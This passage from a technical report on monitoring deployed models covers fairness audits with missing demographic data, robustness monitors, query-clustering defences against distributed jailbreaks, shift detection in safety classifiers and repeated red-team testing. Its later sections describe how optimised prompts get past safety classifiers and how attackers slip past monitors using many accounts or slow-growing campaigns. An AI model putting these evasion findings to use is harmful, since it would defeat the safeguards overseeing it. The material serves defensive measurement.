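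When group labels are missing altogether, an auditor can use other recorded variables to search for patients the model serves badly. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) sorts cases by a variable such as age and adds up how far each prediction error departs from the average error. If the running total drifts further than chance would explain, it splits the cases at that point and repeats the search in each part. It also distinguishes predictions that are consistently too high or too low from predictions that are erratic. However, it needs known outcomes, and a problem it finds among patients over 80 may not coincide with a problem for an ethnic group.

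### Linking records without revealing them

An organisation may hold data on people's group membership that its product teams should not see. LinkedIn's system, described by Osoba and colleagues, lets two teams jointly compute a gap between groups without either seeing the other's data. One team holds estimated race probabilities and the other holds the model's scores and outcomes.

1. The team with the race data randomly changes 5.26% of self-reported answers and combines them with the BISG estimates. It also lowers the most confident probabilities, so that nobody can pick out the members who answered the survey.
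2. Both teams encrypt the member identifiers, each with its own key. Because the order of encryption makes no difference, identifiers that match still match afterwards, and the teams can join their tables without knowing who is in them.
3. The product team encrypts its scores and outcomes with a method that allows addition. The other team computes totals for each group, weighted by race probability, without being able to read the values.
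4. The product team decrypts only those totals. The system deletes all data about individual members.

LinkedIn has used this method on two ranking systems and found no significant difference between groups in either. But it counted a difference as significant only if the groups' confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a weak test. When two estimates are equally precise, the gap between them must be about 1.4 times as large to separate the intervals as to pass an ordinary test of the difference. In one of the systems, ranking quality for every group was also below 80% of that for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues suspect that the members included were not typical, since the measurement leaves out members outside the US and in some US states. Encryption keeps the data private but does not make the inferred probabilities more accurate.

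### Bounding the true gap

An auditor can report every gap that is consistent with the data instead of one doubtful figure. For example, two areas might each have 1,000 patients whose individual group membership is unknown. In the first, 950 patients belong to group A and 50 to group B, and the score flags 200. In the second, 50 belong to group A and 950 to group B, and the score flags 100.

In the first area, at least 150 of the flagged patients must be from group A, because group B has only 50 members there. In the second area, between 0 and 50 are from group A. So the score flags between 150 and 250 of the 1,000 patients in group A, and the rest of the 300 flagged patients are in group B. The demographic parity gap is therefore between 0 and 20 points. Weighting by probability would give a single figure of 9 points, without showing that range. Without the breakdown by area, the gap could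 be up to 30 points in either direction.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou, cited by Xin and colleagues, find the narrowest possible ranges of this kind and prove that proxy data alone generally cannot identify a single value. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) covers the related case where one dataset contains people's groups and another contains the model's inputs. It works out every combined dataset that would fit both.

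Narrower estimates require stronger assumptions. BIRDiE, one method that Xin and colleagues describe, gives a corrected estimate if surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. That might be plausible for hospital readmission, but not for hiring decisions by a recruiter who reacts to names. A hospital that cannot defend the assumption should report the range.

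### How many cases a small group needs

Even with perfect records, a small group may contain too few cases. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% in the larger group and 75% in the smaller one, which makes up 10% of cases, and that 9% of cases in each group are positive. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level. A standard formula gives the number of positives needed in the smaller group:

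n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25 + (0.80 × 0.20)/9] / 0.05²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 9 is the number of positives in the larger group for each one in the smaller. The hospital therefore needs about 640 positives in the smaller group. Only 0.9% of all decisions concern such a case, so it needs about 72,000 decisions. If only 6% of patients had stated their group, it would need 1.2 million, even if those patients were typical.

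Run in reverse, the calculation gives the smallest detectable gap, the one that a test has an 80% chance of finding:

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true positive rates in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positives. The approximate figures below are for a hospital that makes 10,000 decisions a year and has a true positive rate of 80% in the larger group.

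| Data pooled over | Positives in the smaller group | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 7 or 8 | 50 points |
| One year | 90 | 15 points |
| Three years | 270 | 8 points |
| Seven years | 630 | 5 points |

These figures are for a single planned test, and a confidence sequence would need more data still.

Pooling data over a longer period reveals smaller gaps but blurs recent changes. If a 15-point gap opens today, a one-year window will probably reveal it after a year. By then, the average gap over a three-year window will be only 5 points, and it will take about seven more months to reach the 8 points that window can detect. However, a one-year window would usually miss a lasting gap of 8 points. A hospital can use both windows if it accounts for the extra test.

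Merging groups also increases the number of cases in each group. One of LinkedIn's tests compares neighbouring people in a ranking who belong to different groups. LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members for this test because six categories produced too many kinds of pair to find enough of each. But a merged group can look well served even when one of the original groups is not.

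A gentler option is to borrow strength across groups by pulling each group's estimate towards the overall rate, and pulling harder when the group is small:

adjusted rate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

The weight w is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is how much true rates typically differ between groups and σ is the sampling error of the group's own estimate. Suppose the overall rate is 80% and τ is 5 points. A group in which the score caught 12 of 20 positives (60%) gets an adjusted rate of 75%, while a group in which it caught 300 of 500 (also 60%) gets 62%. The adjustment prevents many false alarms over tiny groups. But if the score really does miss 40% of positives in the smaller group, the adjustment would hide most of the harm, so a monitor should also show the unadjusted rate.

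The measured accuracy of the worst-scoring group needs particular caution because it tends to be too low. If twelve groups of 160 people all have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 5 points below that on average, by chance alone. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, warns of this bias and leaves out groups with fewer than 25 cases. Leaving them out is reasonable when ranking groups, but the report should still list them, or readers will assume that somebody checked them.

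### What to report when the data cannot decide

Suppose the hospital tolerates a gap of up to 5 points in either direction. Over a year, the score flags 648 of 810 returning patients in the larger group (80%) and 65 of 90 in the smaller (72%). The gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 17. It is not statistically significant, but reporting "no disparity found" would be misleading because the data are compatible with a gap three times the limit. The hospital should report the result as "undetermined", and use "within tolerance" only when the whole interval lies between −5 and 5.

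Along with that verdict, the monitor should give the interval, the number of positives in each group and the smallest detectable gap, here about 15 points. The KAISEN audits of clinical scores also use a smallest detectable gap. The report should state how many people have no recorded group or outcome, and how much they could change the results. For example, if ten more patients in the smaller group returned to other hospitals, the score's true positive rate for that group could be anywhere from 65 to 75 out of 100. If group membership is inferred, the report should also give the range of possible gaps.

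Tomar adds that a published rate needs a baseline from the same audit. In tests on US census data, hiding some or all of the group labels from the bias-reduction methods changed which method the audit recommended in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed the recommendation in 54%. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a reader who saw only the 37% would blame the missing labels for instability that the audit already had.

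When a result is undetermined, the hospital should also decide what data to collect next. If outcomes are missing, it can follow up a random sample of patients by telephone. If group membership is unknown, it can ask more people which group they belong to or arrange a secure link to records that already contain this information. If the group is small, the hospital can pool data with other hospitals that use the same score, after checking that the score works similarly in each.

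## Checking robustness on live inputs

Fairness monitors need outcomes and group labels, which often arrive late or never. Some checks on robustness need neither, because they test only whether the model's answers are consistent. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, call a run of decisions robust if similar inputs always received similar outputs. For every pair of inputs x and x′ in the run, the rule is:

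if distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, then distance(output, output′) ≤ δ

ε sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar, and δ sets how far their outputs may differ. For a yes-or-no decision, any difference between the outputs for similar inputs is a violation. After each new decision, the monitor searches the history for inputs within ε of the new one whose outputs differ from the new output by more than δ. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and lists them as a witness set for a person to examine.

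### An example with four patients

Suppose the hospital rescales two inputs to its readmission score, age and severity of illness, so that each runs from 0 to 1. The distance between two patients is the larger of their differences in rescaled age and severity, and ε is 0.05.

| Patient | Age | Severity | Score's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Flag |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | No flag |
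| 3 | 0.43 | 0.58 | Flag |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.62 | No flag |

Patient 2 is far from patient 1, so their different decisions don't matter. Patient 3 is within 0.03 of patient 1 and gets the same decision. Patient 4 is within 0.04 of both patient 1 and patient 3 but gets the opposite decision, so the monitor raises an alarm with patients 1 and 3 as the witness set.

The alarm doesn't show that a decision was wrong, let alone which one. Any score with a threshold will separate some patients who are nearly alike. The result also depends on ε, and at 0.03 there would have been no alarm.

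The same rule expresses individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment. If the hospital leaves sex out of the distance, and patient 4 is a woman while patients 1 and 3 are men, the witness set is a possible case of sex discrimination. The hospital learns of it at once instead of waiting 30 days for outcomes. However, someone has to decide which patients count as similar. If every patient in group B differs from every patient in group A by more than ε, the monitor never compares the two groups and cannot detect a gap between them. The monitor also has to keep every past decision, whereas a group fairness monitor can keep a few running counts and discard the records.

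### Searching the history

Finding all earlier points within a given distance is a standard problem in computer science called fixed-radius nearest neighbour search. Gupta and colleagues built a tool, Clemont, that offers several methods:

- **Brute force** compares the new input with every earlier one, so the time grows with both the length of the history and the number of features.
- **A k-d tree** repeatedly cuts the space of inputs in two, which lets the search skip regions that are too far away.
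- **Sorting** gives each input a single key. If two keys are more than ε apart, so are the inputs, and the search can ignore that pair.
- **A grid** divides each feature into intervals of width ε and records the occupied cells in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure from hardware verification. The monitor then compares the new input only with earlier ones in the same or neighbouring cells. Patient 4 shares a cell with patient 1 and is next to patient 3's, so the monitor can skip patient 2.

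Because trees and sorted lists are slow to rebuild, Clemont holds recent inputs in a buffer, searches the buffer by brute force and rebuilds the main index only occasionally. When the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single feature, Clemont can also divide the features among several processors, because two inputs are close only if they are close in every group of features.

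Gupta and colleagues report that the monitors take between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision for models with more than 350 million parameters and inputs with about 150,000 features. Model size does not affect the search, which uses only inputs and outputs. Brute force was the fastest method in all their tests on real models, because no history exceeded 50,000 records. The grid did best on a history of 10.5 million records with few features and a large ε. A laptop with 8 GB of memory was enough for everything except the largest images, which required a machine with 256 GB.

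The image tests mixed ordinary pictures with deliberately altered ones. Models trained for robustness still broke the rule, but less often than standard models. In one set of tests, where a second model measured how similar two pictures were in meaning, the violation rate usually fell as the distortion became more severe. Gupta and colleagues suspect that badly distorted pictures no longer counted as similar to the originals. A falling violation rate can therefore mean that the inputs have got worse.

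A single violation proves that a model is not robust everywhere, but finding no violations does not prove that it is. If patient 4 had gone to another hospital, the monitor would have raised no alarm about the same score. The monitor can also miss attacks, because it can detect an altered picture only if its history contains a similar one. An attacker who sends only the altered version may leave the monitor with nothing to compare it to.

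### Distance from the decision boundary

Other signals come from individual inputs. As the malware example showed, attacks become easier when new inputs lie closer to the boundary between a model's answers. Calculating an input's exact distance from that boundary is infeasible for deep neural networks, and estimating it by attacking every live input would take too long.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested the logit margin as a substitute for an input's distance from the decision boundary that takes little compute. A classifier computes a logit for each possible answer, and the margin is the difference between the two largest. If an image classifier gives "cat" 4.1 and "dog" 3.8, the margin is 0.3. They prove that a threshold on the margin can perfectly separate vulnerable inputs from robust ones for every size of attack only if the margin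 ranks inputs in the same order as their true distance from the boundary.

They then tested 32 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. For 30 of these, a threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust ones. For the other two, it flagged 83% of the robust images, so the threshold is nearly useless for those models. One of the two had the third-highest adversarial accuracy of the 19 models tested on the same pictures, so a robust model doesn't necessarily have an informative margin. Training a small extra network to estimate the distance reduced the share of robust images flagged from 83% to 51% for one model and 33% for the other.

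A monitor could track the share of live inputs that it flags for having a small margin. With a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 20%, the flagged share would rise from 35% to 50% if the share of truly vulnerable inputs rose from 20% to 40%. This assumes that both rates stay the same when the inputs change. Ngnawé and colleagues left the question of whether they do for future research. A small margin doesn't mean that the model's answer is wrong or that anyone is attacking the model.

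A certified radius offers a guarantee instead of an estimate. The usual method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. If a share p of the noisy copies gets that answer, and p is above one half, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 if 90% of the copies agree and 0.06 if 60% do.

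Certifying a single input this way can take 10,000 runs of the model or more. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict p in one run, then subtract a safety margin set using separate calibration data. On four image datasets, the share of images both correctly classified and certified was within 0.84 percentage points of the share from 10,000 runs. The method saved as much computation as its set-up required after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

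That makes it practical to chart the average radius of live inputs, but the guarantee is limited. The main comparison allowed a 25% chance that the predicted radius was too large. The guarantee also assumes that live inputs resemble the calibration data, which is what a monitor for distribution shift is supposed to check. A shrinking average radius is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a steady one is weak evidence that the model is still robust. The method also covers only small numerical changes, such as slightly different pixels, so it would not cover a reworded request to the bank's chatbot.

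### Runs of similar queries

Attackers who cannot inspect a model often search for a weakness by sending it many slightly different inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting this search instead of judging each input alone. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design, in which the system converts each query into a compact set of features, compares it with earlier queries, and rejects the query or bans the account if it is too similar to any of them. This is again a search for close neighbours, but the outputs don't have to differ.

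*Blacklight* (2020), a later defence of this kind, reduced the success rate of leading attacks on image classifiers to as low as 0%. The 2019 detector required a lot of computation and caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack because it reset itself after each detection.

Text is harder to monitor than images. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) gives three reasons. Attackers can reword a request freely, so the monitor has to compare meanings. Ordinary users also send similar requests, so similarity alone is not suspicious. Attackers can also use many accounts, so the monitor has to compare queries from all users. The paper concludes that grouping similar queries will not stop a persistent attacker.

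A monitor that compares requests across accounts can catch more than one that reads a single conversation at a time. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built one to detect harmful tasks that attackers split across accounts (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). It scores how suspicious each request is and clusters requests with similar meanings. When a cluster accumulates enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

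In simulated traffic with 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, this monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while wrongly refusing 1.47% of benign conversations. At the same rate of wrong refusals, a standard monitor caught 55%. With ten benign conversations for each harmful one, this monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns, so detection gets harder as attacks become rarer. Even a 1.47% rate means about 400 wrong refusals in 27,200 benign conversations.

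Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can still evade it.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, explains why it may be impossible to detect some campaigns in which people use many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy. The argument also applies more widely. Ordinary users coordinate too, for instance when hundreds of students ask about the same homework. If a benign group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share π of weeks, any test with a false alarm rate of α per week can detect the campaign in at most a share α/π of weeks. For example, if α is 1% and π is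 5%, the limit is 20% of weeks.

In tests on real chat logs with simulated campaigns, Khilar's monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. But harmless groups running a standard set of test questions through the model also set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks. Attackers made up at least 14% of accounts in the main tests, far more than a large provider would expect. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable.

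### Shifts in a safety classifier's scores

A safety filter gives each prompt a score, usually the estimated probability that it is harmful. A bank can check whether the distribution of these scores has changed, even without knowing which prompts are actually harmful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models trained for the task, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are large language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

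The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over s of |share of recent scores ≤ s − share of reference scores ≤ s|

If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 60% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.30. Leong set the alarm threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams with no shift and taking the 97th percentile of each stream's highest D value.

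Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source. Leong tested the four classifiers on every combination of five kinds of shift, 20 random seeds and two window sizes (the latest 100 or 200 scores), for a total of 800 tests. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all of them. In 694 (86.8%), the alarm came after the shift and a matching stream without a shift triggered none. The other 106 involved false alarms. The average delay was 40 prompts with the shorter window and 46 with the longer one, but it varied widely between classifiers. The table gives delays in prompts for four of the five shifts.

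| Classifier | Paraphrases | Mixed language | Public jailbreaks | Optimised attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 24 | 37 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 | 25 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 42 | 28 | 3.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 | 28 | 8.0% |

The fifth shift was meant to hide harmful text inside long, harmless documents. But the software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful text from two-thirds of them, so the monitor was detecting the harmless documents.

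The prompts before the shift were harmless and those after it were mostly harmful, so the test shows that the monitor detects a sudden change in the kind of prompt, but not that it detects a loss of accuracy. The alarm would also go off if the classifier correctly gave every new prompt a high score.

The false alarm rates are per stream of 500 prompts. A service with 50,000 prompts a day handles 100 such streams, so the same rates would produce roughly two to ten false alarms a day. When Leong made the traffic more varied by adding harmless coding, creative writing and long conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting a new threshold on the mixed traffic brought it down to 2.6%.

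Attackers may also be a small part of the traffic. In a simulation, the monitor detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of prompts came from the new source. CUSUM, the running sum from the section on sequential tests, reached the same detection rate when only 4% of prompts did, after about 930 prompts. On mixed traffic, however, CUSUM raised false alarms in every stream in one run and in 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

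### When a second classifier notices the attack

One test used 22 prompts optimised to make DeBERTa score harmful requests as safe. Leong streamed them through each classifier 40 times, with different seeds and windows. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the attack in 38 of the 40 runs. This is unsurprising because a successful attack gives a harmful prompt the same low score as a harmless one. Llama Guard gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for its reference prompts, and the monitor on its scores detected the change in 14 of its 40 runs.

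The 40 runs are weak evidence for a detection rate because they reused the same 22 prompts, and cutting the prompts to 1,000 characters removed the attack from four of them. Llama Guard's monitor also missed the attack in 26 runs.

A larger test, on 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe, gives better support. It compared two classifiers' scores on each prompt instead of waiting for a distribution to shift. Llama Guard's score differed enough from DeBERTa's to raise an alarm for 37 of the 49 prompts (76%), and Text-Moderation's did for 46 (94%). At least one of the two comparisons raised an alarm for 48. When Leong replaced the attack text with random text of the same length, the comparison with Llama Guard raised an alarm for only six prompts, so gibberish alone does not explain most of its alarms.

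Text-Moderation caught the most, even though it has the same architecture as DeBERTa. The second classifier seems to have worked in this test because the attacker had not optimised against it. An attacker who can optimise against both is much harder to catch. In a separate experiment with two closely related models, 11 of 20 prompts ended up with safe scores from both, but some had started with a safe score from at least one. Of the 13 that both models first scored as harmful, the attack fooled both on six.

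### What a quiet monitor means

Suppose the bank's filter faces 1,000 attacks in March and detects 80% of them. The dashboard shows 800 detected attacks, and the other 200 get through. In April the dashboard shows only 200 detected attacks. Attackers may have lost interest and made only 250 attempts, of which 50 got through. Or they may have made another 1,000 attempts with a new method that the filter detects only 20% of the time, so 800 got through. The bank can't tell which happened from the dashboard, because the number shown is the number of attacks multiplied by the share detected, and the bank doesn't know either one.

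A monitor can also fail for simple technical reasons. Some services score prompts with a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. When Leong limited three such models to 16 tokens (short pieces of text) per reply, none returned a valid score for any of 100 inputs, because the hidden reasoning used up the limit. If the software records a default score for each empty reply, the chart shows a steady line. Counting empty replies as failures prevents this.

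Recalibrating a monitor with new reference data prevents false alarms when ordinary traffic changes, but it can also make the monitor miss attacks, because inputs from any attack already under way become part of the reference data. In Khilar's tests, an attack that grew slowly while the monitor was learning what was normal sharply reduced every detector's detection rate, in two cases to nearly zero.

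Collecting more traffic does not solve the problem, because undetected attacks are not labeled as attacks. To estimate the share of attacks its filter misses, the bank needs to send a known number of them itself.

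## Repeating adversarial tests on the deployed system

One round of attacks on the bank's own assistant gives their success rate on a single day. If the bank regularly repeats the round under the same conditions, a change in the rate is evidence that the system has changed.

### Designing the programme

The bank should attack the whole system that customers use, including its filters, instructions and tools, not just the language model. Suppose the model complies with 10% of attacks and the filter blocks 80% of the harmful replies, so 2% of attacks succeed. If an update to the filter cuts the share it blocks to 60%, the success rate doubles to 4%. A test of the model alone would still give 10%. Recording which layer stopped each attack shows where the loss occurred.

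If the assistant can make payments, testers need a copy of it with dummy accounts and a rule for what counts as a successful attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for web-browsing agents that distinguishes between diverting an agent from its user's task and completing the attacker's goal. By that rule, if an assistant starts a fraudulent payment but doesn't finish it, the attack has diverted the assistant without fully succeeding.

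*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of prompts and a fresh one. For the bank, the fresh set would contain newly discovered attacks. A jump in successful attacks on the fixed set suggests that the system or the judge has changed, while a rise only on the fresh set may just mean that the attacks have improved.

It also helps to send each harmful request in plain form. Maple and colleagues tested eight openly available models with plain harmful requests and with the same requests rewritten as attacks. The share of unsafe replies was 11.1% for the plain requests and 18.7% for the attacks, a difference of 7.6 percentage points that they call the resilience gap. If both rates for a deployed assistant rise by five points the next month, it has become more likely to answer harmful requests in general, but if only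 the rate for attacks rises, it has become easier to trick.

The bank should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, filter, instructions or tools, and also on a schedule to catch unannounced changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it meets set standards for safety and performance.

Each test also needs several tries, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the bank tries an attack once a month and the attack works 10% of the time, it will fail in nine months out of ten on average. With 20 tries, the chance of at least one success is 88%. The bank should record the share of tries that succeed. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, points out that an attack that adapts over several steps counts as one try.

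### From 20 successes to 40

Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeeded last month and 40 of 1,000 succeeded this month. The rate for both months together is 3%, so

z = (0.04 − 0.02) / √[0.03 × 0.97 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] = 2.6

If the attempts are independent and nothing has changed, a difference at least this large in either direction occurs in about 0.9% of comparisons. A bank that makes the comparison every month needs a sequential test, for the same reasons the hospital does.

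Attack attempts are rarely independent. Testers tend to write many variants of a few attacks, and the variants succeed or fail together. Suppose each month's attempts come from 20 newly chosen attack families, with 50 attempts in each. The variance is then larger by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of attempts per family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same family. If ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. The 1,000 attempts are then equivalent to 290 independent ones, and the z-score falls to 1.4. Chance alone produces a difference that large about 16% of the time.

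Using the same families every month removes the variation that comes from choosing new ones. But if all 20 extra successes come from one family, the bank has found a weakness to repair and has little evidence that the assistant has become weaker against the other 19. Results can also cluster by request. Maple and colleagues built their attacks from only 24 requests per type of harm, which is one reason they did not publish each model's results by type of harm.

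Sending identical prompts in both months helps, because the bank can then look only at the prompts whose outcome changed. Suppose 15 of last month's 20 successes succeed again, along with 25 new ones. Then 25 prompts have gone from failure to success and five have gone the other way. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results, gives

z = (25 − 5) / √(25 + 5) = 3.7

Pairing helps only when the same prompt tends to have the same outcome. If none of the prompts that succeeded last month had succeeded again, the counts would be 40 and 20 and the z-score would be 2.6. Pairing also doesn't remove clustering, since the 25 new successes could all be variants of one attack. To allow for that, the bank can calculate the change within each family and treat the 20 families as the sample.

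*RADE* also suggests tracking the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between versions. Here, the outcome type changed for 30 of 1,000 requests, or 3%, although the success rate rose by only two percentage points. A person should read those 30 requests.

As with fairness gaps, a report of "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also recommends. With 1,000 independent attempts a month and a starting success rate of 2%, the bank has an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the rate reaches about 4.2%. Even if none of the 1,000 attempts succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 300 successes in 100,000 attempts by attackers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines this problem of rare failures in detail.

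### Errors by the judge

The rise from 20 to 40 could also come from the judge that decides which attacks succeeded. Rearranging the earlier formula for judge error gives

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. Last month's measured attack success rate of 2% then corresponds to a true rate of 1.1%. If the assistant's style of reply has changed and the judge now miscounts 3% of failed attacks, this month's measured rate of 4% also corresponds to a true rate of 1.1%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system. In monitoring, this means checking the judge's accuracy again for each new version of the assistant.

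Judges differ widely in how many successful attacks they report. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a specially trained classifier and three general chat models with human labels on 596 replies. The classifier found 97% of the real successes, but 16.5% of the replies it counted as successes were failures. The chat models mistook fewer failures for successes but found only 6% to 65% of the real successes. For every 100 real successes, the classifier would report about 117 and the least sensitive chat model about seven. Gao also showed that someone with access to the classifier's internals could reverse its verdict in 21 of 30 cases where it had been confident and correct.

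*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six methods for judging jailbreak attempts, using two sets of human-labelled replies. The best method, JADES, breaks a harmful request into parts and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92% of replies in one set and 95% in the other. Another common method, JailbreakBench, matched them on 85.5% of the second set, but 35% of the replies it counted as successful attacks were failures. Its overall agreement was still high because most attacks in that set had failed.

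Huang and colleagues found their JailMeter judge to be 95% accurate on that second set. Mu ran the method with a different underlying language model and ranked it below three others. A judge's published accuracy may therefore not hold when it runs on a different model.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains that repeated tries produce more false successes as well as more real ones. JADES had a false positive rate of 5.8% on the first set. If its errors were independent, ten tries per attack would produce at least one false success for 45% (1 − 0.942^10) of attacks that never work. Its errors on the same prompt are probably correlated, which would lower the figure. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correcting for the judge's false positives.

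The bank can limit the problem by having people label a random sample of replies in every round, including some that the judge marked as failures. If the bank changes the judge, it should also rescore last month's stored replies with the new one.

### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of openly available language models. An automated search built a varied collection of attacks for each model. Mitra ran the search three times per model from different random starting points, then replayed each collection on the other three generations. An attack counted as successful if a small language model classified the reply as harmful and not a refusal.

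| Share of prompts | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks developed against that model: harmful reply | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| The same attacks: any reply that is not a refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| 400 standard requests: harmful reply | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was the easiest to attack and Gemma 4 the hardest. All three runs against Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any run against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, though, the results for two models would separate completely by chance 10% of the time (2 of the 20 ways to divide six runs), so Mitra does not claim statistical significance. The models also differ in size, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images, so the study can't establish why its rate was higher.

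As the second row of the table shows, counting every reply that is not a refusal as a success makes the rate two to three times as high, even though many of these replies contain nothing harmful. Mitra counted them this way in the first version of the study. The harmful label is also uncertain. Of 46 replies that the small judge model labelled harmful, a larger one gave the same label to 34.

When Mitra replayed a collection of attacks on another model generation, only 1.4% to 7.9% of them produced a harmful reply. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have made these rates 6 to 16 times as high and wrongly suggested that many old attacks still worked.

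A fixed test set can therefore overstate the robustness of a new model. Attacks developed against Gemma 2 succeeded 19% of the time on that model, but no set of attacks developed against another generation succeeded more than 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. A company that upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and reran its old attacks would have recorded a large improvement, even though attacks developed against Gemma 3 worked more often on it than the old ones had on Gemma 2. Much of the apparent improvement is a selection effect, because the search had kept attacks that worked on Gemma 2.

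The 400 standard requests, which nobody had tuned to any of the models, did reveal the decline. Their success rate rose from 5.2% to 11.3%, which gives a z-score of about 3.1 if the requests are independent. A fixed set should therefore include prompts chosen regardless of whether they worked, and the fresh set should include attacks developed against the current version.

An overall rate can also hide a weakness in one category. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the success rate fell from 83% to 2% for cybercrime requests, but was still 53% for misinformation. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) found that, across 32 models, newer ones wrote more secure code overall, but some of the newest made types of error that their predecessors had avoided.

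### The date in the system prompt

Many chat models receive hidden instructions that include the current date, so the same test sends a slightly different prompt each day. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured the effect of changing the date in *The Date You Didn't Set*. They started with 786 attack prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, with the date set to 26 April 2026. When they repeated the test with that date, all 786 succeeded again, with identical replies.

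They then changed only the date, using eight random days from 2024 to 2026. Between 15% and 32% of the attacks failed, depending on the day. More than half failed on at least one day, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. A monitor that replayed these stored successful attacks on a different day could have reported that the model had become up to 32% more resistant, although nobody had changed it.

This is another selection effect, because the set contained only prompts that had worked on one particular date. The researchers did not test whether attacks that failed on that date would work on others, but their results on ordinary test questions suggest that some would. Across six models, changing the date switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, but accuracy moved by only 2.3 points because the switches largely cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%.

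The effect also varied by attack family. Depending on the date, 58% to 93% of attacks in one family still worked, compared with 81% to 93% in another. Date effects can therefore add to the clustering problem.

Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date and recording it with the results. None of the 11 widely used evaluation tools they examined fixes the date by default. A bank can fix it in a test copy of its assistant, but customers will use the assistant with the real date. The bank could therefore also run a sample of prompts under several dates to learn how much of the monthly variation comes from the date alone.

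### Detecting an unannounced model change

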